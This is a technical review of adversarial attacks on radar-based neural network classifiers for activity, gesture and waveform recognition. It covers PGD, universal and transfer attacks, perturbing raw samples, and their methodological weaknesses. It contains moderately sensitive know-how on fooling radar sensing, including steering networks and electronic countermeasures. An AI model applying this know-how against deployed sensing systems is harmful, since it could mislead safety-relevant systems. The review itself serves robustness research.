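In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2022), Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde attacked the spectrogram itself. They used a public data set from Glasgow with 1,752 recordings of six activities: walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. Zhou, Yu and colleagues used the same data in *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition* (2024), and report that the radar operated at 5.8 GHz with chirps lasting one millisecond. Twenty volunteers took part.

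To make a spectrogram, Czerkawski and colleagues summed the range cells, which left one complex number per chirp. They then took Fourier transforms over windows of 64 chirps, each overlapping the last by 48, and resized the result to 128 velocities by 128 time steps. Unlike most spectrograms, this one keeps the phase, because the networks receive the real and imaginary parts as two channels. Each input therefore has 32,768 values.

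They trained two convolutional networks, the larger Model A and the smaller Model B. They used half of the recordings for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter (438) for testing. They balanced this split by activity but don't mention separating people, so the same volunteers probably appear in both training and test data. This makes the task easier than in the gesture experiment, where every test subject was new to the network.

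PGD ran for 20 steps and could change each value by at most 0.1. Without an attack, Model A classified 86% of the test recordings correctly and Model B 89%. Under attack, both misclassified every recording.

This happened even though Czerkawski and colleagues had regularised the networks by adding random noise as strong as the signal to their inputs. Tolerance of random noise gave the networks little protection against coordinated changes.

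They also tried two changes to the training. In adversarial training, the network learns from examples altered by PGD, with their correct labels. In temporal augmentation, it learns from examples shifted in time. The table gives the accuracy for each combination, with the last column showing it for the worst of several time shifts.

| Network | Training | Unaltered | PGD | Worst time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
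| Model A | Standard | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Model A | Adversarial | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Model A | Temporal | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Model A | Both | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Model B | Standard | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Model B | Adversarial | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Model B | Temporal | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Model B | Both | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

With 438 test recordings, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The effect of adversarial training under PGD is much larger, but even the best network in the table misclassifies 60% of the attacked recordings. Adversarial training also made Model A more sensitive to time shifts, lowering its accuracy on shifted recordings from 0.76 with standard training to 0.58. Adding temporal augmentation raised it to 0.81.

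### Shifts in time and velocity

A model should recognize the same activity when a spectrogram starts slightly later. To test this, Czerkawski and colleagues stretched each test spectrogram to 148 columns, then cropped it to 128 adjacent columns at whichever of the 21 possible starting positions gave the worst result. With standard training, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points for Model A and 12 for Model B. In one example, Model A misclassified standing up as drinking.

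How harmless these shifts are depends on their length. Czerkawski and colleagues describe them as a few milliseconds long and put one step at about 4 ms, or 8 ms for longer recordings. But the largest shift is 20 steps, which is 80 to 160 ms by their own figures, and the true length may be far greater. According to Zhou and colleagues, each recording lasts 10 seconds, which works out to 68 ms per step across 148 columns. The largest shift would then be 1.4 seconds, enough to cut off the beginning of a fall.

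The stretching may also account for part of the drop. If the networks learned from whole recordings squeezed into 128 columns, every movement in the shifted test inputs lasts 16% longer than in training, even at the first of the 21 positions. A later run with a different input supports this, because Model B reached 0.86 on the worst shift but only 0.85 on the unaltered recordings. The worst-shift score could not be higher if the unaltered recordings were among the 21 candidates.

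Model A misclassified one recording of a person picking up an object as "sitting down" at shifts of 5, 9, 13 and 17 steps, which are four steps apart. Czerkawski and colleagues suspect that the network had learned features tied to particular positions. Downsampling inside the network could also produce this pattern, because a layer that keeps every fourth column responds similarly to shifts that differ by four.

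Shifts in velocity had a stronger effect. Czerkawski and colleagues moved the spectrogram up or down by as many as 10 rows, wrapping rows that left one edge around to the other. Each row covers about 0.2 metres per second at the radar's settings, so a 10-row shift equals the speed of a fast walk. As the recording of the person picking up an object moved away from zero velocity, both networks became highly confident that it showed walking. They were more confident when the shift suggested motion away from the radar, perhaps because the volunteers walked in that direction more often. Motion away from the radar also favoured "sitting down", while motion towards it favoured "standing up" and "fall".

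These answers are less clearly wrong. People don't pick up objects while their whole body moves at 2 metres per second, and net velocity is a sensible clue for walking. Czerkawski and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the clue fails for a person on a treadmill. The velocity test shows which clue the networks use, but the time test is better evidence of a fault, provided the shifts were short.

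### Brittle features and transfer

Czerkawski and colleagues attribute both the time-shift errors and the PGD result to overfitting. They think the networks learned features that predict well within the data set but generalise badly. They build on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which attributes adversarial examples to "non-robust" features, patterns in the data that are highly predictive but easily disturbed. In one experiment, described in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered images slightly towards another class, labelled them as that class and trained a network on them. The network still did well on ordinary images, so the alterations must have carried real information about the class.

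Those findings don't quite support the claim about overfitting. A non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, generalises to new data from the same source but is easy to change on purpose, whereas an overfitted feature fails on new data even without an attacker. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) makes a related distinction between small patterns tied to robust features and patterns that are artefacts of the data set. In a spectrogram, faint echoes from a swinging arm could be an example of the first kind, and the background of the room an example of the second. Only the second kind would be expected to fail in another building.

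There is some evidence of artefacts in the Glasgow data. Zhou and colleagues trained a deeper network on the data, mapped which cells influenced its predictions, and found that it tended to rely on background areas. But Czerkawski and colleagues tested their networks only on recordings from the same collection, where the networks were right almost nine times in ten. To show that the features generalise badly, they would have needed to test on recordings from other rooms, people or radars.

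Their transfer experiment tests more directly whether the perturbations exploit the data or the quirks of one network. Perturbations computed on Model B lowered Model A's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.39, and those computed on Model A lowered Model B's from 0.89 to 0.41, both with standard training. Each network lost a little over half of the recordings it had classified correctly. The perturbations must exploit something common to both networks, plausibly because the networks share training data. The remaining recordings were still classified correctly after transfer, although white-box PGD had caused every one to be misclassified. Some perturbations may therefore exploit what *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights.

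The combined training helped far more against transferred perturbations than against white-box attacks. Model A with both kinds of training kept an accuracy of 0.86 on perturbations from the standard Model B, compared with 0.32 under a white-box attack. Perturbations from networks trained with temporal augmentation transferred best, and reduced the accuracy of the standard versions of both models to about 0.25.

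A more recent experiment suggests that shared data alone doesn't ensure that attacks transfer between networks. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, trained seven networks to identify six people by their walk. Four were standard image classifiers and three were designed for radar, and all were at least 95% accurate on unaltered data. The attacks were targeted, meaning that each tried to make a network identify one walker as a specific other person. The networks took a colour image of the spectrogram as input, and the attacks could change each colour value by up to 16/255.

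Yang and Yang's own method concentrates the perturbation on the parts of the spectrogram with the largest gradients. It succeeded in 97% to 100% of white-box attempts. Perturbations from ResNet50, an image classifier, worked on the closely related ResNet18 in 71% of cases but on the radar-specific networks in only 15% to 17%. Perturbations from MSF-Net, one of the radar networks, worked on the image classifiers in 2% to 4% of cases. Yang and Yang report an average success rate of 35.5% for their method, but this includes attacks on the source network itself. Without those, the average is about 25%.

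All seven networks had learned from the same spectrograms, so a perturbation that relied only on patterns in the data should have transferred more evenly. It seems that architecture affects which of those patterns a network uses. Czerkawski and colleagues' two models, both convolutional with filters of the same size, may have transferred well partly because they were alike. (Their attacks were also untargeted, which makes transfer easier.)

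### Cadence-velocity diagrams

If a network relies too much on when a movement happens, one remedy is to remove that information from its input. Czerkawski and colleagues did this by retraining both models on cadence-velocity diagrams, which keep only the magnitude of a Fourier transform along time. They then repeated the tests.

| Network | Training | Unaltered | PGD | Worst time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
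| Model A | Standard | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Model A | Adversarial | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Model B | Standard | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Model B | Adversarial | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Accuracy on unaltered recordings was about the same as with spectrograms, and the sensitivity to time shifts nearly disappeared, as expected mathematically. The larger claim is that these networks are naturally more resistant to adversarial examples. Under PGD, their accuracy was 0.58 and 0.27 with standard training, compared with zero for both spectrogram networks, and about 0.8 with adversarial training. Perturbations also transferred poorly between the models, leaving accuracy between 0.77 and 0.86.

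This comparison is fair only if the attacker had equal power in both cases, but Czerkawski and colleagues don't state whether PGD altered the diagram itself or the spectrogram from which they computed it. If it altered the spectrogram and passed the gradient back through the transform, ±0.1 meant the same in both experiments, and the diagram did make the attack harder. If it altered the diagram, as an attack on a network's input normally would, the meaning of 0.1 depends on how they scaled the diagram, which they don't report either.

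The scaling of the Fourier transform alone can make a large difference. Software may leave the transform of 128 time steps as a plain sum, or divide the sum by √128 or by 128. The table shows the minimum change to the spectrogram that would have the same effect as changing every value in the diagram by the full 0.1. An attacker who edits the spectrogram directly can change both the real and the imaginary part of each cell by 0.1, a combined magnitude of 0.14 per cell.

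| Definition of the transform | Equivalent change per spectrogram cell (root mean square) | Compared with 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.009 | 16 times smaller |
| Sum divided by √128 | 0.10 | 1.4 times smaller |
| Sum divided by 128 | 1.13 | 8 times larger |

Many software libraries use the plain sum by default. If Czerkawski and colleagues used it without rescaling the diagram, the attacker would have had a sixteenth of the power, and the higher accuracy would be weak evidence about the representation. With the last definition, the diagram would be even more robust than the results suggest. Any rescaling, for example to values between 0 and 1, would change these factors.

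A perturbation budget that was too small would also explain the other results. It would produce weak transfer, which Czerkawski and colleagues instead take as a sign that the remaining non-robust features are less specific to the training data. It would also make adversarial training look unusually effective, because the attacks would be weak. The robustness isn't uniform in their own results either, since Model B with standard training misclassified nearly three quarters of the attacked diagrams.

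Running PGD on the spectrogram for both kinds of network, with the same perturbation limit, would remove most of the doubt, though an altered spectrogram may not correspond to any signal. Raising the limit step by step until accuracy reaches zero would also help, by showing how large a change each representation withstands.

Zhou and colleagues later got less favourable results for the cadence-velocity diagram on the same recordings, although they tested ordinary corruptions such as noise, missing frames and changes of speed instead of attacks. Their ResNet-18 network made fewer errors with the diagram than with the spectrogram when they added noise, but more when they stretched the recordings in time or dropped frames. Its average relative error over nine kinds of corruption was 30% higher with the diagram. Stretching a recording changes how often each movement recurs, which is what the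 diagram measures. Adversarial training on ordinary spectrograms, with a limit of 0.1 and 20 steps, lowered the average relative error by 27%. They describe the diagram's transform as reversible, so their version may retain the phase that Czerkawski and colleagues removed, and the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

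## Activity heatmaps and voxelised point clouds

A network that recognises squats or jumping jacks can take as input a dense map of echoes or a sparse set of detected points. In *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked one network of each kind, in work first presented at the INFOCOM networking conference in 2023. Their targeted attacks include universal perturbations, each of which must push many different recordings towards the same wrong activity.

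### The two networks

The heatmap network is a convolutional network that takes velocity-distance heatmaps (another name for range-Doppler maps) as input. Each cell holds an echo strength, so a slightly altered value is still a possible echo strength.

The other network's input is a grid of voxels, the small cubes into which software divides the space in front of the radar. Its data and design come from *RadHAR* (Singh, Sandha and colleagues, 2019), and the data cover five activities: boxing, jumping jacks, jumping, squats and walking. The radar stores each detected point with its position, radial velocity and strength. In one example record, a point is 11.07 metres away and 38.7 degrees to the right, with a velocity of zero and a strength of 13.6 dB. In the voxel grid, this point only adds one to its cube's count. The grid discards velocity and strength, so the network has to infer movement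 from how the counts change between frames.

Each frame has 10 × 32 × 32 cubes, and each input covers two seconds, or 60 frames. An input therefore contains 614,400 counts, compared with 504,000 values in the gesture experiment, but nearly all the counts are zero. A time-distributed CNN applies the same convolutional layers to every frame, and a bidirectional LSTM then processes the sequence forwards and backwards. Singh and colleagues report an accuracy of 92% for this design, compared with 90% for a bidirectional LSTM without the convolutions.

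The test set contains 3,538 inputs of 60 frames each, but a new input starts every 10 frames, so neighbouring inputs share 50 frames. Without overlap, the 21.4 minutes of test recordings would yield only about 640 inputs. A success rate on this test set is therefore less precise than one measured on 3,538 independent inputs.

### The objective

The attack minimises the sum of an adversarial loss and a weighted distance:

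minimise over δ: L(f(x + δ), t) + λ · D(x, x + δ)

Here x is the original input, δ the perturbation, f the network and t the attacker's target activity. The loss L falls as the network becomes more confident in t. D measures how far the altered input is from the original, and λ sets the weight given to that distance. A smaller λ makes the attack succeed more often but with larger changes to the input. If λ is too large, the attack may leave the input almost unaltered and fail.

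This is similar to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which weights the adversarial term instead and also sets no cap on the size of the perturbation.

The choice of D affects where the changes go. A squared L2 distance penalises every altered cell in proportion to the square of its change, so it penalises one large change more than several small ones with the same total. An L∞ distance penalises only the largest change, so the attacker can alter every other cell by up to that amount without increasing the penalty. On a heatmap, this favours small changes spread over many cells. On a voxel grid, both distances allow changes that amount to a fraction of a point.

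### Why voxel counts need whole numbers

Each voxel holds a count of points, so a real radar frame can only give it a whole number. The network will still compute an output for a fractional count such as 2.3, because its layers multiply and add any number they receive. The file format may also allow fractions. The preprocessed RadHAR data take up about 70 GB, which works out at eight bytes per count, the size of a double-precision floating-point number.

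A gradient-based attack on voxels will produce fractional counts unless something prevents it, so Xie and colleagues include a discretisation step that turns the altered counts back into whole numbers.

Suppose, for example, that a network takes only four cubes as input, which hold 2, 0, 1 and 0 points. It multiplies these counts by 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, adds the results and subtracts 2.1. If the total is above zero, the network outputs the attacker's target.

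| Input | Counts | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0, 1, 0 | −0.5 | Correct activity |
| 0.3 added to every cube | 2.3, 0.3, 1.3, 0.3 | +0.1 | Target |
| The same, after rounding | 2, 0, 1, 0 | −0.5 | Correct activity |
| One whole point added to the first cube | 3, 0, 1, 0 | +0.1 | Target |

The fractional attack appears to succeed with a change of only 0.3 per cube, but rounding to the nearest whole number restores the original input exactly, because it erases every change smaller than 0.5, whatever the size of the grid. Rounding can also enlarge a perturbation. If the attacker adds 0.6 to every cube, the rounded counts are 3, 1, 2 and 1, so each change grows from 0.6 to 1. An attack on voxels should therefore count as a success only if the network still outputs the target after rounding, and the size of the perturbation should be measured on the rounded input.

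The last row of the table shows that a valid attack may exist even when rounding has undone the fractional one. Finding it is harder because rounding, like a detection threshold, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. An attacker can round only at the end and hope that enough of the perturbation survives. Alternatively, the attacker can use the gradient to choose the most useful cube, add a whole point there, run the network again and repeat. This takes more computation but keeps the counts valid at every step.

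Discretisation restricts an attacker far less on stored range-Doppler frames than on voxel grids. In the gesture data, the permitted values span about 130 grey levels, so rounding moves a cell by a tiny fraction of its range. In a voxel grid, the smallest possible change is often the difference between an empty cube and an occupied one. The L∞ norm is then not very informative, because every valid change to the counts has an L∞ norm of at least 1. If no cube changes by more than one point, the squared L2 norm is the number of altered cubes, which is easier to interpret.

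Counts also can't be negative, so an attacker can't remove a point from an empty cube. Even non-negative whole numbers don't guarantee a realistic input, though. An added point could float above the person's head for a single frame, and the voxel network has no velocity or strength with which to check it. (Attacks on individual points that carry velocity and radar cross-section face further constraints.)

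### How the universal perturbation works

A sample-specific attack solves the optimisation again for every recording, whereas Xie and colleagues build a universal perturbation by iterating over a small set of them. Ozbulak and colleagues trace universal perturbations to work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on image networks. For a targeted attack, an iterative construction of this type runs as follows:

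1. Choose a target activity, collect a few recordings of other activities, and set δ to zero.
2. Add the current δ to one recording and run the network.
3. If the output isn't yet the target, compute a further change that moves this recording towards it, and add that change to δ.
4. Limit the size of δ, or penalise it through the distance term, and restore valid values.
5. Go on to the next recording, and pass through the set again until δ works on enough of them.

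A change to the perturbation that helps the attack on one recording may hurt it on another. Repeated passes over the set favour changes that help on most recordings, and these are the most likely to work on recordings the attacker has never seen. A fair test must therefore use new recordings. If windows overlap, neighbouring windows must also not fall on both sides of the split, or the "new" inputs will contain mostly the same frames used to build the perturbation.

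Each target activity needs its own perturbation, so an attacker who wants to produce any of the five RadHAR activities must store five perturbations. Each one has to work on the other four activities, which look quite different from one another. For example, a boxer's feet stay in roughly the same place, while someone walking crosses the grid.

Universal perturbations should also look different on the two inputs. On a heatmap, the attacker can raise some cells and lower others in every recording. On a voxel grid, the attacker can lower a count only where the recording has a point, and the occupied voxels change from person to person and from frame to frame. A universal voxel perturbation must therefore consist mostly of added points, which form the same pattern in every recording whatever the person is doing. A defender could easily find this pattern by comparing several inputs.

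The attack also depends on whether the attacker edits the data before or after the software cuts it into windows. An attacker who edits finished windows can add the same 60-frame pattern to each. But RadHAR windows start every 10 frames, so most frames belong to six windows, at a different position in each. If the attacker edits frames before they are cut into windows, every window can receive the same pattern only if that pattern repeats every 10 frames. This leaves 102,400 values to choose instead of 614,400. Such an attack would be more realistic but probably weaker.

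### The black-box attack

The black-box version is a transfer attack. Xie and colleagues train its source network, the substitute, by knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs.

Distillation usually relies on the full list of class probabilities, because these contain more information than the winning label. Suppose the target network gives a recording a 90% probability of being a squat, 8% of being a jump and 2% of being anything else. The label is "squat", but the probabilities also show that the recording looks more like a jump than like boxing. In its usual form, training minimises

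−Σₖ pₖ(x) · log qₖ(x)

where pₖ(x) is the probability that the target network gives to activity k, and qₖ(x) is the substitute's. The sum is smallest when the two lists agree. Many implementations first flatten both lists, so that the small probabilities have more influence on the training.

Training a substitute network requires many inputs, and an attacker may have only a few recordings. Xie and colleagues therefore use a generator network to produce artificial inputs. The target network supplies probabilities for each input, and the substitute learns from these pairs. The generated inputs don't need to look like real recordings of a particular activity, because the target network labels them, but they should cover the kinds of input that the attack will later produce. A substitute can agree with its target on every ordinary recording and still have different gradients, in which case the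 perturbation won't transfer.

The attacker still needs a lot of access. They must feed artificial heatmaps or voxel grids into the target system and read its output, ideally as probabilities. A fitness device that displayed only the predicted exercise, such as "squat", would reveal much less, so the attacker would need more queries to train an equally good substitute model.

### Success rates and perturbation sizes

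The abstract of the 2023 conference paper gives an average success rate of over 90%, which is high for targeted attacks. The network's ordinary errors explain little of it. A network with the 92% accuracy that Singh and colleagues report misclassifies 8% of its inputs. If those errors are spread evenly over the four wrong activities, an unaltered recording receives a given wrong label about 2% of the time.

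However, an average over such different attacks can hide large differences in success rate. The experiments combine two networks, sample-specific and universal perturbations, and white-box and black-box attackers, which makes eight possible settings. If all eight had equal weight in the average, seven could reach 100% while the eighth reached only 20%. If black-box attacks had half the weight, their own average could be as low as 80%. The average therefore doesn't show whether heatmaps or voxels are easier to attack, or how much less successful universal perturbations are than sample-specific ones.

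The rate is also reported without a perturbation size. A rate of 90% would be alarming if the attacker had added three points to a two-second recording, but unremarkable if they had added three thousand. Distances on the two inputs aren't directly comparable either, because heatmap values measure echo strength and voxel values count points. For the voxel network, the most useful figures would be the number of points added and removed per frame, alongside the number the radar originally detected.

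Xie and colleagues say that their evaluation emphasises the attacks' potential applicability in real-world scenarios. That is reasonable for an attacker who can already overwrite the network's input. Any other attacker would need a whole-number count of points, and each added point would also require an echo at the right distance and angle, in the right frame, and strong enough to pass the detection threshold.

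### Whether these were the first targeted attacks

Xie and colleagues claim the first targeted attacks on millimetre-wave activity recognition and wrongly describe the earlier attack by Ozbulak and colleagues as untargeted. Ozbulak and colleagues list four possible goals for an attacker, from easiest to hardest: lowering the network's confidence, causing any error, causing one chosen error, and causing one chosen error by altering only part of the input. They state that they evaluate only the two hardest, both of which are targeted.

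Their formulas confirm this. Their version of BIM steps down the gradient of the loss for a chosen class, as a targeted attack does. Their padding attack also requires the network to output the chosen class after the change but not before it.

Xie and colleagues may still have been the first to demonstrate universal targeted perturbations for whole-body activities, and the first to attack voxel counts. The RadHAR activities involve the whole body. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked networks that recognise hand gestures, although their title calls the task human activity recognition, and they didn't separately test whether one stored padding sequence works on new recordings.

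They also write that earlier work neglected discretisation, which isn't true of Ozbulak and colleagues, who rounded every altered value to one of 256 grey levels. But extending this to point counts is a real contribution, because rounding interferes with the attack much more when most values are zero.

### Inference-time attacks from 2025 and 2026

More recent attacks on radar recognition of human movement have concentrated on spectrograms. *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals* (2025) disturbs an activity classifier while it is in use by adding artificial frequency variations to the transmitted radio signal. These variations smear the micro-Doppler pattern of the echo. This physical attack needs control of a transmitter instead of access to stored data.

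The closest recent digital attack is by Yang and Yang (2026), whose results on walking data appeared in the discussion of spectrograms. They also tested it on a second data set, again of six people, who walked, punched, jumped, crawled, crept and ran. The networks still had to identify the person, not the activity, so a perturbation had to make one person look like another across all six movements. The data set is small, with 694 training and 141 test spectrograms. The seven networks were between 94% and 99% accurate on unaltered data.

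Yang and Yang's method addresses a problem that any targeted transfer attack may face. If several classes resemble one another, a perturbation aimed at one of them can end up at a neighbour instead. Their attack runs for 200 iterations and tries to prevent this in several ways:

- It averages the source network's outputs over real spectrograms of the target person, and steers the altered input towards that whole pattern of probabilities as well as towards the label.
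- In every iteration, it picks another person at random and pushes the input away from that person.
- It crops up to three regions where the gradient is largest, fills the rest of the image with background, and requires the attack to work on these crops too.
- Every 20 iterations, it adds random noise to the update, so that the search doesn't settle on a poor solution.

On the second data set, this raised the targeted success rate by about 4% over the strongest competing method, compared with about 7% on the walking data.

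Yang and Yang's transfer rates on the walking data, between 2% and 17% for many pairs of different architectures, are far below the average of over 90% that Xie and colleagues report. Much of the difference may come from how the substitute was trained. Yang and Yang trained their networks independently on the same spectrograms, so the source network never learned from the target network's outputs. A distilled substitute does learn from those outputs, so it may share more of the target's weaknesses. The tasks, inputs and perturbation sizes also differ, so a direct test would have to attack the same radar network through both an independently trained source and a distilled one.

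## Raw radar samples and the signals behind spectrograms

Apart from the attack on Doppler signals by Yang, Zhao and Yan, the attacks described so far changed the data after at least one Fourier transform. An attacker can also edit the raw samples, which the radar then processes into a changed map. Each sample affects every cell of the map, so a tiny change in the raw data can cause a large change in one cell. Working back from an altered spectrogram to a signal is harder, because the spectrogram may not match any signal.

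### Gradients and processing gain

Write x for the raw samples, F for the range and velocity transforms together, and z = Fx for the complex map. Suppose the network reads only the magnitudes |z|, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The gradient with respect to the raw samples is then

∇ₓL = Fᴴ(g ⊙ z/|z|)

The factor z/|z| gives each entry of g the phase of its map cell. Fᴴ, the conjugate transpose of F, is an inverse Fourier transform up to a constant, so passing the gradient back to the raw samples takes little more computation than one extra transform. The formula fails only where a cell is exactly zero, which receiver noise makes very unlikely. If the network's input is the map in decibels, the gradient is also multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/|z|. A cell 40 dB weaker than another is then 100 times as sensitive to the same change in z, so such an attack will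 tend to concentrate on weak cells.

To raise a single cell, an attacker can add a tone whose frequency within each chirp and phase advance between chirps match that cell. With N samples per chirp and M chirps, the transforms add up NM samples. The tone's contributions all line up, so its power grows by a factor of (NM)². The noise contributions have random phases, so their power grows only by a factor of NM. Relative to the noise, the tone gains

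10 · log₁₀(NM) decibels

For 256 samples and 128 chirps, this processing gain is about 45 dB. A tone 35 dB below the noise in the raw data therefore stands about 10 dB above it in one map cell, where it could pass for a weak object. In the raw data, its amplitude is only a 56th of the typical noise value. (This assumes complex samples. The window functions that most radars apply before each transform cost a few decibels.)

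The L2 norm does not reflect this effect. If the software divides the transform by √(NM), the tone has the same L2 norm in the raw data and in the map, but its largest change to a single value is 181 times greater in the map. By contrast, a change to a single raw sample spreads evenly over all 32,768 cells.

When the loss depends mainly on one cell, the gradient over the raw samples is close to a pure tone, and FGSM's sign function turns it into a square wave. This raises the chosen cell by 27% more than a pure tone with the same peak value would, but it also creates false echoes in other cells. The strongest of these has a third of the amplitude added to the chosen cell, which makes it 9.5 dB weaker.

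Raw samples are whole numbers because the converter that digitises the signal has a limited set of levels. If the noise has a typical size of 10 levels, the tone in the example has an amplitude of about 0.18 levels, and adding it and rounding to the nearest level returns every sample to its original value. The attacker can preserve the tone by rounding at random, so that a desired change of 0.18 levels becomes a change of one level in 18% of cases. The rounding errors add a little noise, but the average still follows the tone. Discretisation therefore protects raw samples much less than it protects voxel counts.

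### Universal patches on raw data

Valtl and Issakov (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on the Raw Data from a Frequency Modulated Continuous Wave Radar*, describe what they believe are the first universal patches for raw radar data. Their three algorithms compute these patches and identify the areas of the raw data to which the network is most sensitive, so engineers can examine them more closely.

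On a gesture recognition task, the attacks lowered accuracy from 97.0% to as low as 16.5%. Guessing would give 12.5%, which implies eight equally common gestures. This result is in one respect more informative than the earlier attack on gesture frames, because the networks in that work were much less accurate before the attack.

A network that assigned every input to the same gesture would also score 12.5%. The patch may therefore work by adding a pattern that the network classifies as one gesture, whatever the hand is doing. Universal perturbations for images often have this effect. An attack computed separately for each recording could push accuracy below the guessing rate, as PGD did when it reduced the accuracy of two spectrogram networks to zero.

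The other task comes from autonomous driving. The network outputs a steering value between −1 and 1, and the attacks shifted it by up to 0.3, or 15% of the full range. Valtl and Issakov also successfully tested these results on a demonstrator. In another paper, *Frequency Modulated Continuous Wave Radar-Based Navigation Algorithm using Artificial Neural Network*, they describe a small platform that uses a 60 GHz radar to follow an object ahead of it. *Autonomous Platform based on Small-Scale Car for Versatile Data Collection and Algorithm Verification*, by Valtl, Mendez and colleagues, presents a small self-driving car that can collect data without endangering anyone in traffic.

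The seriousness of a steering error of 0.3 depends on how long it lasts. In a single frame it might barely move the vehicle, but a universal patch could push the steering the same way in every frame. The maximum error doesn't distinguish between these cases. The abstract also gives no patch sizes for either task, so the patches can't be compared with the very small changes that misled networks on gesture frames.

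A patch's shape in the raw data determines how it changes the range-Doppler map. A long, regular pattern can concentrate in a few cells, while a short burst raises many cells slightly. Interference from another car's radar often appears in raw data as short bursts. Valtl and Issakov consider universal raw-data patches especially important for analysing interference.

### Why an altered spectrogram may have no signal

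Czerkawski and colleagues attacked spectrograms in which a new 64-chirp window starts every 16 chirps, so each chirp belongs to four windows, except near the ends of the recording. The spectrogram therefore holds about four complex numbers for every one in the signal, and these four can't vary independently.

A much smaller case shows the problem. Take a signal of three samples, 1, 3 and 2, and two windows of two samples each, so that the middle sample belongs to both. The Fourier transform of two samples is just their sum and their difference. An attacker raises the first sum from 4 to 5:

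| Value | Original | After the edit | After returning to a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, first window | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Difference, first window | −2 | −2 | −1.75 |
| Sum, second window | 5 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Difference, second window | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

After the edit, the first window implies that the middle sample is 3.5, while the second still implies 3, so no signal matches both. The usual inverse transform averages the two values. The result is 1.5, 3.25, 2, the signal whose transform is closest to the edited values. In that transform, only three quarters of the attacker's change remains, and the three values that the attacker did not edit change by smaller amounts.

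With fourfold overlap, the loss is larger. If an attacker changes every cell of the complex spectrogram at random and then computes the closest signal, about a quarter of the perturbation's energy remains, so its L2 norm halves. An optimised perturbation may lose more or less than this because it isn't random. The loss may also be concentrated in the cells that affect the network's output most, in which case the success rate drops further than the norm would suggest.

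Resizing restricts the attacker further. Czerkawski and colleagues stretched the 64 velocity rows to 128. With ordinary interpolation, at most 64 of the 128 values in a column could vary independently in a real recording, but their PGD attack could change all 128 independently.

An attacker can avoid these problems by optimising the signal itself. A spectrogram is a differentiable function of its signal, so the gradient passes back to the samples as it does for a range-Doppler map. Every altered spectrogram then has a matching signal, because it is computed from one.

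### From an altered image back to a signal

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, start from the image instead. They consider a receiver that picks up a radar's transmissions and identifies the waveform from a colour image of its spectrogram. They simulated Barker-coded pulses (whose phase flips in a fixed pattern), Costas signals (which hop between frequencies) and chirps. The noise power ranged from a tenth of the signal power to ten times the signal power.

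Their first attack edits the image and can change each colour value by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. To improve transfer, it accumulates the gradient over successive steps, smooths it, and randomly transforms the image during the attack.

An image altered in this way is hard to turn back into a signal, for two reasons besides the overlapping windows. The colour scale assigns one colour to each magnitude, so changing red, green and blue independently can produce a colour that isn't on the scale, as it can in the colour images that Yang and Yang attacked. The image also stores only magnitudes, but the inverse transform needs phases too.

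Ma and colleagues' second attack, STDS, works on the complex spectrogram so that it can keep the phases:

1. Compute the complex spectrogram of the original signal, and separate its real and imaginary parts.
2. Convert them to a colour image, run the network on it and compute the loss.
3. Pass the gradient back through the colour scale to the real and imaginary parts, and change each by 0.001 times its gradient.
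4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then combine the two parts and apply the inverse transform.

The result is an altered signal, and subtracting the original leaves the perturbation.

This solves the colour and phase problems but not the overlap problem. Step 3 changes each cell separately, so neighbouring windows can imply different values for the same sample, and the inverse transform averages those values. Because the attack computes its loss before this averaging, it never optimises the image that the receiver would produce from the final signal. Ma and colleagues don't state whether they measured success on the edited spectrograms or on new ones computed from the altered signals.

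The table compares the two attacks, using averages of the rates that Ma and colleagues report for each network.

| Setting | Image attack | STDS |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, five networks | 100% | 94% |
| Transfer from those five to four small networks | 63% | 59% |
| Transfer within two families of similar networks | 61% | 46% |

The attack seems to lose some strength when it is converted back to a signal, mostly when it transfers between similar networks. But the two attacks also differ in other ways. STDS lacks the random transformations and accumulated gradients that help the image attack transfer, and it doesn't cap the size of the change. The STDS rates are also less precise. They are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test signals, whereas the other rates fit a test set of about 600. For ResNet18, the white-box success rate of STDS is 80% in one table and 100% in another.

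Of the 40 rates at which the two attacks transferred to the small networks, 21 lie between 66% and 67.5%. If the three waveforms were equally common in the test set, a network that gave the same answer to every input would be wrong two thirds of the time. Many of the target networks may therefore have assigned every altered signal to a single class. This would still be a failure of the network, but it would mean that the perturbation had moved all the inputs towards one class without finding a separate weakness for each waveform.

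The size of the change is also uncertain, because Ma and colleagues give an average L2 norm of 2.286 but no image size or scale. For a 224 by 224 pixel image with colour values between 0 and 1, that norm would correspond to a change of about 1.5 levels out of 255 per colour value.

### Range profiles and ultra-wideband echoes

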